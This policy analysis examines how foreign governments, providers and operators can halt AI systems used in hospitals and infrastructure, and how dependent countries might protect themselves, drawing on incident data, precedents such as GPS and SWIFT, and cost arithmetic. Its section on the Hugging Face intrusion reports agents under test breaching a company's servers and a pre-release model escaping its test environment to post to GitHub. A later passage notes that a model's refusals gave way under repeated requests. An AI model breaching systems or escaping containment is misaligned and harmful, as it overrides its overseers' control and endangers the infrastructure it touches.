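The best evidence on how often people stop harmful AI systems comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit. The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop his rules for classifying incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately read the reports on the remaining 1,400.

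For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether stopping it had been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements between the models using a procedure he had registered in advance, and he judged some of the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. In the remaining 1,213, he found that about 80 per cent of harmful systems kept running.

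Under Perez's strict definition, withdrawing a system after the harm is over doesn't count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez coded the incident as having no stop.

Companies, agencies and courts made most of the 241 stops, but platforms and cloud firms made 34 by cutting off the system. An automatic technical cutoff, which most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", worked in only 32 of the 241.

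Perez didn't class any of the 1,213 systems as impossible to stop. In 632 of the incidents without a stop, he judged that one had been possible in principle but that something was missing:

| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| Total | 506 | 126 |

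The physical harms are the most relevant to infrastructure, but the cases where the technology was missing also included other harms. Of these 51 cases, 24 involved vehicles or robots and 18 involved chatbots or similar systems, with most of the 18 concerning self-harm or medical advice.

The finding that most systems kept running is fairly solid. The two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, and of the 677 incidents they coded identically throughout, 82.6 per cent had no stop. They agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent of incidents, which scores 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even when the models agreed, they could be wrong. Perez checked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five.

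The split between law and technology also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classed harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to take it down. Claude gave that rule as a reason in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thought the main problem was that software can't reliably screen out such content would get a very different total.

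The database relies on public reports, so a hospital that notices a fault and quietly switches off its assistant before anyone is hurt will probably never appear in it. A government therefore can't use the 80 per cent figure to estimate how often halts fail in general. Perez also didn't measure how much harm the 241 stops prevented, or how much they caused the people who had been using the systems. A dependent country would need to know both before deciding whether a foreign party's power to halt its models makes it safer.

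### Who stopped the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing is better documented than most incidents in the database. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and had begun containing the damage before the two companies made contact. OpenAI (2026) reported that its own security team had also noticed unusual activity.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, as the software developer Simon Willison recounts, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. During the four days OpenAI took to trace the intrusion to its own agents, a government with the power to halt any AI model would not have known which one to halt.

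Hugging Face did not need this power because it could defend its own servers. This suggests good local defences may sometimes protect infrastructure better than authority over a provider. But Hugging Face is a technology company with a capable security team, and many hospitals would have noticed the intrusion later or not at all.

The breach also shows that a provider can have a safety mechanism but not have it switched on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concluded that the safeguards used in the company's public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe if they had been on. This is OpenAI's retrospective judgement of its own product, but it is fairly believable because the admission is awkward for the company.

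OpenAI did pause another of its models that summer. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the pause came after the pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This was too late to prevent the escape, though it may have prevented something worse.

### When stopping is dangerous

Chemical plants need an orderly shutdown because they hold material that is hot, under pressure or reacting, and simply cutting the power may let a reaction run out of control. Staff first respond to an alarm. If a measurement still crosses a set limit, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to a safe condition. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection.

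These layers still depend on people understanding what they see. In 2014, staff at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, wrongly blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with condensed water, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

Attackers can also turn a shutdown system against the plant it protects. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely, and was discovered only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. A remote means of halting AI in hospitals would be a similarly attractive target.

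On a railway, stopping one train affects the others on the line and can leave passengers somewhere dangerous. On current British trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver without applying the brakes, so the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. But passengers need to know that someone has heard them. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and began climbing out onto the track.

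A shared AI model creates similar connections between operators. A hospital that loses its triage assistant might normally send some patients to another hospital nearby. If both hospitals use the same model, a halt will leave both sorting patients on paper, and neither will have spare capacity. A fallback that depends on other operators may therefore fail when a foreign government halts the model for all of them.

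The June 2026 order took a tool away from people trying to make infrastructure safer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview, the version before Mythos 5. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs that the model found in a single release. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless because it deprived defenders of the technology while attackers could find similar abilities elsewhere.

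Krikorian's figures suggest that the loss may have been smaller than he implies. By late May, Anthropic had counted 1,596 flaws disclosed in open-source software, and developers had patched only 97 of them. He acknowledges that there were too few people to sort and fix the bugs, so defenders who lost the model for a few weeks still had plenty of known flaws to work on. He also notes that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. If rival models were that close, defenders could have switched to one of them.

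### Safe states and fallbacks

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm until someone decides what to do next. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act uses the term without defining it. The train at Lac-Mégantic would have been in a safe state if enough hand brakes had been set. An AI assistant that only gives advice may be in a safe state as long as everyone in the control room knows it is off.

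An assistant that can act on other systems needs more care to halt. Suppose a grid company's assistant is halfway through rescheduling maintenance crews when somebody halts the model, so only some crews have new instructions. In an orderly shutdown, the company would first block new tasks, then finish or cancel those in progress, give a named person a list of every change the assistant had made, and finally disconnect the model. A sudden foreign cutoff disconnects the model first, so staff have to find the unfinished work themselves.

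A model that helps control equipment is harder to halt safely. According to CISA and its partners, small predictive models in some industrial controllers help keep equipment in a known safe state. A foreign provider can't simply switch these models off, because they run on the controller itself. But if an operator ever gave that job to a hosted model, a halt could remove what was keeping the equipment safe. The operator would need a conventional safety system that worked without AI.

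Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting an AI system's permissions and connections from the start, requiring human approval for important steps, and keeping a way to reverse its changes. A system with fewer permissions leaves less work unfinished when halted, though it may also be less useful.

Fallbacks get worse if nobody uses them. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely too much on AI may lose the skills to run equipment safely without it. After five years with an AI assistant, a hospital could still have its paper forms but few nurses who had ever used them to triage patients. The better the model works, the less practice staff get at managing without it, so a sudden halt can become more harmful while everything seems to be going well.

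The agencies also warn that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime and distract staff, which is a reason for caution about automatic halts, especially if another AI model triggers them. Their guidance closes by emphasising human decisions, failsafe mechanisms and the detection of unusual behaviour, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. However, it is written for operators, who can plan their own shutdowns, and it can't prevent a foreign government from halting a model before the control room is ready.

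### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows why fallbacks matter. Suppose officials discover a flaw in a hosted model that many hospitals use. Let *p* be the probability that the flaw will cause serious harm if the model keeps running, *H* the harm a halt would prevent in that case, and *C* the harm the halt would cause, including delayed treatment. On average, halting is better if *pH* is greater than *C*.

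Suppose a flaw in the model has a 2 per cent chance (*p*) of causing $5 billion in harm (*H*), and halting the model would cost $400 million (*C*). The expected harm, *pH*, is $100 million, which is less than the cost of halting, so it is better to keep the model running. If the hospitals have a well-practised fallback that cuts *C* to $40 million, halting becomes the better choice, even though the flaw is no more dangerous.

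The fallback also reduces the evidence officials need. They should halt a model only if the probability of harm is above 8 per cent (*C* divided by *H*) without a fallback, or 0.8 per cent with one. But if officials routinely halted models over a 2 per cent risk, 49 out of 50 halts would prove unnecessary. Even if each decision was sensible, a dependent country could reasonably suspect incompetence or a political motive after the tenth false alarm.

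A short pause can make sense even when a full halt does not. Suppose the $400 million is the cost of a full halt lasting 20 days, at $20 million a day, and investigators can find out in one day whether the flaw is dangerous. Pausing for that day costs $20 million, and a 2 per cent chance that the model must stay off for the other 19 days adds $7.6 million on average. The total is $27.6 million, much less than the $100 million of expected harm from doing nothing.

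The pause is only worthwhile if the investigation is quick, though. If it took four days, as OpenAI's tracing of the Hugging Face breach did, the pause would cost $86.4 million on average and would barely be worthwhile. At five days it would cost $106 million, and leaving the model on would be better. The example also spreads the cost evenly over the 20 days, but in a real hospital the first hours are probably the worst, which makes even a short pause less attractive unless staff have some warning.

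Real decisions are harder than this because nobody knows *p* with any precision, and many people would object to putting a price on deaths. A government might also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe. Still, a government that disagrees with the result has to say which number it thinks is wrong.

### Why two governments can reach opposite decisions

The calculation so far includes everyone's losses, but governments mostly consider their own. Suppose attackers could use the same flaw mainly against companies in the provider's home country, so that 80 per cent of the harm would fall there and 20 per cent in the dependent country. Most of the hospitals that would lose the model are in the dependent country, which would bear 90 per cent of the losses from a halt.

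| Whose losses count | Expected harm | Cost of halting without a fallback | Better choice | Cost of halting with a fallback | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries | $100 million | $400 million | Continue | $40 million | Halt |
| Home country only | $80 million | $40 million | Halt | $4 million | Halt |
| Dependent country only | $20 million | $360 million | Continue | $36 million | Continue |

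Without a fallback, the home government would halt the model even though this costs the two countries together $300 million more than it saves. With a fallback, halting benefits the two countries overall, but the dependent country would still object. The governments agree on every fact and are acting in good faith, but they disagree because each country's share of the harm that halting prevents differs from its share of the cost of halting. If a country bore the same percentage of both, the best decision for it would also be the best overall.

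Requiring the home government to compensate the dependent country could fix this, because it would lead the home government to the right decision with or without a fallback. With a fallback, halting saves the home country $76 million and leaves the dependent country $16 million worse off, so the home government could cover that loss and still benefit. Without a fallback, it would have to pay $340 million to save $40 million, so it would leave the model on. But governments rarely agree to such duties, and the two would probably argue over how much the halt had cost.

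The dependent country may also want a halt when the home government does not. If a flaw mainly endangers patients in the dependent country and a halt would mainly cost the provider money, the home government has little reason to act. This disagreement is less serious because the dependent country can disconnect its own hospitals.

### What drills and data would settle

Governments could measure the harm a halt would cause by switching models off in planned drills. A health ministry could pick several similar hospitals, disconnect the AI assistant in half of them for one shift, and compare waiting times and mistakes between the two groups. Extra staff would stand by to restore the assistant if patients were in danger. Repeating the drill a year later would show whether staff were losing the skills they need to work without the assistant. The ministry should also disconnect all the hospitals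 in one city together, since a foreign cutoff would affect them all at once.

Such drills are difficult because, as Thapa and colleagues point out, infrastructure runs continuously and leaves little time for testing. A grid company could start with a simulator and then run a drill on the real grid on a spring night when demand is low. Providers should take part too. Thapa and colleagues suggest measuring the time from detecting a problem to containing it, which would show how much harm a halt could still prevent.

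The probability of harm is harder to measure. Perez notes that California, New York and the European Union require companies to report serious AI incidents, but none provides for publishing individual reports. The AI Kill Switch Act's exception for structured testing would also apply to reporting, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A more useful incident register would include near misses and faults that someone stopped in time. It would also record how long each halt lasted, who lost service and whether the danger was real.

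The June order could already provide some of this evidence. Anthropic and the organisations using Mythos 5 could publish how many flaws they found and fixed before, during and after the shutdown. Some American organisations regained access several days before foreign ones, so researchers could also compare the two groups, although the gap may be too short to show much.

If drills showed that hospitals coped well for a few days without their models, there would be a good case for letting a home government halt a model early on limited evidence. If patients came to harm within hours despite a practised fallback, that government should need much stronger evidence, and the hospitals should probably not depend so heavily on a model that someone abroad can switch off.

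## Whether a dependent country can put itself beyond a cutoff

A hospital can make itself harder to cut off by buying American technology in a more independent form, choosing a European-owned supplier, running a downloaded model, or using one its own country has trained. How well each option works depends on the kind of cutoff. Sanctions on a customer bar every American supplier from serving it, while an order against a model withdraws that model from all its customers but leaves other models available.

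### Sovereign clouds from American companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell "sovereign" clouds, which give foreign customers more local control. EU residents operate Amazon's version, according to Chavez, and Amazon plans to restrict that work to EU citizens. Microsoft offers European oversight, lets customers hold their own encryption keys, and promises to challenge any order to suspend its European operations. It also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. Google's products range from software controls on its ordinary servers to systems with no outside connection.

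American sanctions still bind a US parent company when its European subsidiary runs the service. If the US Treasury sanctioned a European hospital, Amazon could not lawfully avoid the ban by having its European subsidiary serve the hospital on its behalf. The subsidiary's managers might want to refuse to cut off the hospital, but Amazon owns the subsidiary, supplies its software and would face the penalties in the United States.

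Customer-held encryption keys prevent the provider, and any government that can give it orders, from reading stored data, but they don't prevent a cutoff. A hospital with its own keys would still lose its triage assistant if the service stopped.

Microsoft's Swiss copy is at least intended for this kind of emergency. But a European partner would need data centres and engineers who understood the code. It might also need permission from the US government, because US export controls can apply to American software abroad. The code that runs a cloud also doesn't include the weights of other companies' models.

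Sovereign clouds offer even less protection against an order like the one in June 2026. Businesses that used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, not on the platforms or their customers, so it would have made no difference who staffed the data centre.

Google's disconnected systems are the hardest to switch off, unless the software has to renew a licence online. But after a cutoff, a hospital using one would get no new models, security fixes or help from Google's engineers.

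Missing those fixes is becoming more dangerous, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had built working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases. A disconnected system is harder to reach, but an intruder who got into the building's network would find flaws that others had already repaired.

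Chavez thinks sovereign clouds can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to challenge it, which is less than the full independence their name suggests. Even a week's delay would help a hospital move its records and prepare its staff. The hospital also gives up little capability while the system stays connected, because it uses much the same American technology.

### European ownership rules

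The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to solve the problem of the American parent company by changing who owns the provider. It would sort cloud and AI services into four assurance levels. The lowest requires infrastructure located in the EU, and the highest requires control of the full supply chain without interference from other countries. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for sensitive work and sometimes replace a foreign service with a European one. Chavez thinks the Act could shut American providers out of the middle levels, though the European Commission would have some room to certify non-European companies.

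The Act was still a proposal in July 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it becomes law. That process took about three years for the AI Act.

European ownership removes one legal risk. US sanctions barred Microsoft from serving Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, but they don't bind a Dutch company with no American parent in the same way. Such a company may still fear being sanctioned itself, as ProcoliX did when it stopped serving the court.

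Chavez's main objection is that a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software and models, so Washington could stop it anyway. He warns that Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, provides some evidence for his objection in an index of national AI projects, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite. About 70 per cent of the projects had at least one foreign partner, and most of those partners were American. The think tank concludes that countries building data centres to escape American clouds mostly become dependent on another layer of American technology.

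A country would feel the loss of some foreign inputs much sooner than others. A European company that resells a hosted American model could lose it within hours, while a lack of software updates would take weeks or months to matter and a lack of new chips could take years. European ownership therefore gives little protection to a service built on a hosted American model, but much more to one that runs stored weights on chips it already has.

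### How good the open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the easiest way to get such weights, and many of the best are Chinese. These Chinese models cost much less to run than American ones, and a downloaded copy can't be shut down remotely. Reiners thinks Europeans may find them irresistible, even though European governments have recently become more worried about the security of Chinese technology.

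These models are some months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months across a broad range of abilities. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months for recent open models, including the previous version, GLM-5.2. That was an improvement on most of 2025, when the gap was six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

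Some of these comparisons may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on an online forum, used 17 standard tests. Open models were eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions but only four to six months behind on those with public questions, possibly because developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not.

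Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July, is an example of this gap. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), asked several models to write attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, which the leading models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. It completed a simulated network intrusion once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

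The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public version that a foreign defender pays for may refuse some of the same work, so Kimi K3's practical disadvantage could be smaller than the scores suggest.

Much infrastructure work doesn't need the newest model. Woodward and Rogoyski give the examples of sorting security logs, deciding which software to patch first and reviewing code. A triage assistant that is good enough now should still be good enough in six months. A delay in getting newer models matters more to cyber-defenders whose attackers already have them.

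If open models stay six months behind, a disconnected American system that was the best available when its updates stopped would keep its advantage for about six months. By then, the hospital could download an open model at least as good.

Running a large open model is expensive, though less so than its size suggests. Moonshot's licence lets other organisations run its Kimi K3 model on their own infrastructure, TechInformed reports. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at three to five billion dollars. At that price per chip, 64 would cost about two to three million dollars, before electricity and staff. A national grid company could probably afford this, but rural clinics would need to share a system.

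### Whether later versions will be available

China may not keep publishing its best models. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

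The proposed controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or direct software connections. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt, so a hospital could keep a model it had downloaded. Public consultation ended on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the proposal.

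Beijing's proposal is almost the reverse of the June order. It would leave hosted services alone and supervise transfers of the technology behind them. That is unhelpful for a country seeking independence, because it needs the weights themselves.

So far Beijing seems willing to let releases continue. On 22 October a social media account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the account also said AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans.

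One proposed ban is more worrying for infrastructure operators. It covers the core technology of AI agents that serve China's own key information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a Chinese state media report. If Chinese companies develop especially good agents for running a power grid, foreign grid companies may not be able to get them.

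Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. A dependent country should therefore treat each new Chinese release as useful but not assume that another will follow.

The US government could also make Chinese models harder to get. Reports in July that it was considering restrictions led Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies to defend open-weight models publicly. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that if the United States regulates which foreign open models its allies may use, an ally's main service and its substitute could both depend on the US government. They recommend storing lawfully obtained weights domestically in advance, because a download site can close as easily as a hosted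 service.

### Training a national or shared model

A country that trains its own model doesn't have to rely on anyone else to publish one. But keeping up with the best models is beyond almost every country. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and they expect the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Their estimates show how much cheaper it is to run and adapt existing models:

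| What the country pays for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or specialist field | Single-digit millions of dollars per model |
| Staff and facilities to test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Domestic servers to run models for government and infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| A 100,000-chip cluster for frontier work | $3 billion to $5 billion |
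| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | Nearly $40 billion |

Even countries that spend heavily on AI remain dependent. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024 and has produced its own open-weight Falcon models. It still needs American chips, and it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get them. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 megawatts for a frontier training cluster.

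Countries can share the expense of building a model. The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. But the chips will still be imported, and one American company, SpaceX, already has about 550,000 in a single facility. The partners must also decide who may halt the shared model, and a country such as Portugal would gain little if its neighbours could cut it off instead of Washington.

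Matching an older model is much more realistic. Better training methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined country can build something like last year's model. But it can usually download one that is just as good, so training from scratch is mainly useful in case nobody publishes good weights in the future.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection instead of a race to build frontier models. Operators would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. The country would store that model's weights and have enough domestic servers to run it. It would also negotiate access with the supplying governments, share computing power with its neighbours and train people to evaluate and run models. They think most countries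 should improve basic cyber security before paying to train models, because the same money would almost certainly buy more protection.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Open weights protect a dependent country from a cutoff because nobody can withdraw them, but this also makes them dangerous. AISI lists among their benefits that providers can't change or retire a model already in use. It also warns that developers who release weights permanently lose the ability to monitor misuse, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model.

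Safeguards inside an open-weight model are a weak substitute, because people who have the weights can often remove them easily. Even with its safeguards in place, Kimi K3 attempted the attacks that the British and American testers asked for. AISI found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but that repeating the request a few times changed its response.

An operator can still stop its own copy, and the national regulator may be able to order other operators to stop theirs. Finding out about a fault is harder, because the developer of a downloaded model may not know who is using it and therefore whom to warn. A country that relies on stored weights needs its own monitoring and a register of which operators run which model.

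Switching off a hospital's copy of an open-weight model doesn't stop criminals from using their own copies. That danger comes from the decision to publish the weights, not from the hospital's use of the model, because criminals could download it anyway. A government should therefore be much more cautious about funding the release of a highly capable model than about using one that is already public.

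A country can also hold weights without publishing them. It could keep a national model on guarded servers, or license a closed model from a foreign company and run it locally. Either would be hard to halt from abroad, but the country could still withdraw the model from every hospital that used it. Getting a company to agree to such a license is difficult, because anyone who stole the weights could make them public for good.

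### Adding a second provider

A contract with a second provider is a cheaper defence, and it would have been enough for many users in June, when other companies' models stayed available. Providers commonly charge by use, so a standby account may cost little until the operator needs it. Most of the expense is in preparation. A hospital, for example, would have to connect its triage assistant to the second model and test it on the same cases as the first, since a model that handles chest pain well may be worse at recognising a stroke.

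A second provider helps if the first one drops the customer or a government halts a single model. A second American provider doesn't help if the US government sanctions the operator, because both companies would have to stop serving it. A service hosted by a Chinese company could continue, but the operator would then depend on the Chinese government and might have to send the service sensitive data. A European provider would avoid some of these problems, but its model would probably be weaker.

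Two American companies could also become unavailable together if officials were worried about an ability that all the best models share. Even if the second provider stayed open, thousands of other customers might switch to it at once and slow it down. An operator that can't tolerate slow service should reserve capacity, which makes this defence more expensive.

For a small clinic, a second provider and practised paper procedures are probably enough. A national grid company or cyber agency has more reason to pay for stored weights and its own servers as well, because it is a more likely target and losing its tools would affect many more people.

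### Testing without the foreign service

The best evidence that a country is beyond the reach of a cutoff would be a test in which engineers disconnect the foreign service and the domestic substitute takes over. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests of this kind for important security work. The engineers would block traffic to the provider, cancel the operator's credentials and stop all updates, then compare the substitute's speed and errors with the foreign model's.

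Engineers testing whether a country's hospitals could withstand an American cutoff would need to disconnect more than the model. A domestic substitute might still rely on an American sign-in service, or on a cloud that holds the hospitals' records. To simulate sanctions, the engineers should remove every service that an American company supplies, including technical support. They should also run several hospitals on the substitute at once, because a server that can handle one hospital may fail when the whole country needs it.

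An hour-long test would show only that the switch works. A month-long test would show whether local staff could repair faults and keep the software secure without foreign help. If the substitute could run for three months, the country could withstand an order like the one in June, but it would still be vulnerable to an embargo that stopped it from replacing worn-out chips for several years.

A technical test also can't show whether a domestic company would keep serving a customer that the United States had sanctioned. A government could reduce that doubt for its most important services by running the substitute itself, with its own servers and staff.

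## Whether a promise not to cut off service can be believed

Domestic servers and stored weights are expensive, and many countries would rather have a promise from the US government that it won't cut off AI service to their hospitals and power grids. But a promise matters most in a crisis, which is also when the government that made it has the strongest reasons to break it.

### The commitment problem

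A promise not to cut off service raises what economists and political scientists call a commitment problem. While a country is choosing its technology, the US government wants it to believe the promise so that it will buy American models. Once the country's hospitals depend on those models, the government may gain more by threatening a cutoff than by keeping its word. The country can foresee this, so it may refuse to rely on the promise even if the officials offering it are sincere. It then pays for an alternative it might not have needed, and American companies lose a customer.

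Suppose that breaking the promise would cost the United States $2 billion in lost sales and damaged trust. Washington would do better to keep its word if a cutoff would win only $500 million in trade concessions, but not if a cutoff would be worth $10 billion in a war or a bitter diplomatic quarrel. The promise would therefore protect a hospital during minor disputes but not during a major conflict, when it most fears a cutoff. Ten years without a cutoff would also prove little, because Washington might never have had enough to gain from one.

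A promise not to cut off service becomes more credible if the government would lose more or gain less by breaking it, or if it no longer has the means to do so.

### What a president can revoke

The US government's power to cut off a country comes mainly from sanctions and export control statutes, which only Congress can repeal. Chavez points out that limits on that power are much less durable if they exist only in a programme or an executive order, because any administration can end them overnight while keeping the power itself. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, directed leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

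The United States has already withdrawn preferential treatment that it had granted allies in writing. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced AI technology and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. Some countries welcomed the end of the caps. But as Woodward and Rogoyski note, the underlying export law remained in force, and the Commerce Department used it against Anthropic's models a year later.

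### GPS and Galileo

The closest precedent for a promise not to switch something off is the US satellite navigation system, GPS. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, causing errors of up to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice, called Selective Availability, but the satellites could still degrade the signal. In September 2007 the US government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have this capability. American law also requires the Defense Department to provide the civilian signal continuously, worldwide and free of charge.

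Removing the feature made the promise more credible, because a later president can't turn on a feature that a satellite doesn't have. But the first satellite without it did not launch until December 2018, and the military can still jam the signal in a particular area.

Europe still built its own system, Galileo. It could easily have stopped in 2007, when the private companies that were supposed to help pay for Galileo failed to agree on terms. Instead, two months after the American announcement, EU governments agreed to fund the project with €3.4 billion of public money. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances are "never fully credible", even between friends. Chavez argues instead that the strongest American commitment came too late, after Europe had started building.

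The history fits both explanations, and Europe also wanted the jobs and the industry. The United States has not degraded the civilian GPS signal worldwide since 2000, so the history doesn't show that the American promise was empty. One reason it hasn't is that American aircraft, phones and banks use the same signal, so degrading it everywhere would hurt Americans too.

Foreign AI users had some of this protection in June 2026 because the order also cut off American customers, who had good reason to complain to their own government. If providers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could spare Americans, and Washington would face much less pressure at home.

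### SWIFT and the Data Privacy Framework

The United States has also accepted limits on its access to European data. Accessing data is different from cutting off a service, but the two cases show what it took to make Washington accept a limit.

In 2006 the New York Times revealed that the US Treasury was collecting records of European payments from SWIFT, the banking network, to trace terrorist funding. Europe gained bargaining power when SWIFT began keeping its European messages on servers in Europe, where the US could not easily subpoena them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement on access in February 2010. Under the agreement that took effect that August, the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each American request, and overseers appointed by the EU can block searches of the data.

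The SWIFT agreement is fairly credible because the Treasury needs European cooperation to get the data, but Europol's review of the Treasury's requests has been less impressive. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors found the written requests too vague for Europol to check properly. A reviewer of AI cutoffs would have the same problem if officials described the danger only in general terms.

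The EU-US Data Privacy Framework lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. In return, the US government limits its surveillance of that data and lets Europeans complain to a special review court. If the US government abandons these commitments, the EU can suspend the framework, which would hurt the American companies that depend on those transfers.

But these safeguards rest on an executive order that the next president could revoke. Chavez would put them into a statute that also protects the reviewers from dismissal. He cites *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, to argue that good rules are not enough if a president controls the people who apply them. Philippe Latombe, the French MP who called the June order a kill switch, challenged the framework in court. The EU's General Court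 dismissed his case in 2025, and his appeal was still pending in July 2026.

### The chips promised to the United Arab Emirates

The Trump administration has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips if it meets agreed security terms. The arrangement grew out of a 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company. The two governments later added security standards, audits and joint oversight. After their first working group met in the spring of 2026, officials called the supply promise "ironclad".

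No statute backs that promise. Chavez thinks that breaking it without a compelling reason would still hurt Washington, because officials have made the promise publicly and repeatedly. The Emirates also spends enormous sums on AI, so American companies would lose a major customer. But US officials could decide that the Emirates had broken the security terms and stop supplying chips without admitting to breaking the promise.

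A promise about chips is also easier to rely on than a promise about a hosted model, because if Washington broke it, the Emirates could keep using the chips it already had. The chip promise didn't cover models, and the Emirates had no such fallback when Fable 5 went offline. A few weeks later, the Emirati official Omran Sharaf said trusted partners should help shape such controls so that they are not "something that gets imposed", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

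### What Europe asked for when it joined Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative, begun in December 2025, to secure the supply of everything AI depends on, from minerals and chips to energy. The EU signed the initiative's founding declaration on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Fable 5 was still offline at the time.

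The day before the announcement, Roberto Viola, who signed for the EU, warned that American limits on frontier models could harden Europe's position by adding to fears that outsiders can switch critical technology on and off (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*). His main request in Washington was guaranteed access to American chips and models, and he didn't get it.

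Another European request succeeded. Reiners writes that France dropped its objections to joining after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on machines made by the Dutch company ASML. No one can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, so Europe had leverage with Washington. It used that leverage to protect its freedom to export, and signed without a guarantee of access.

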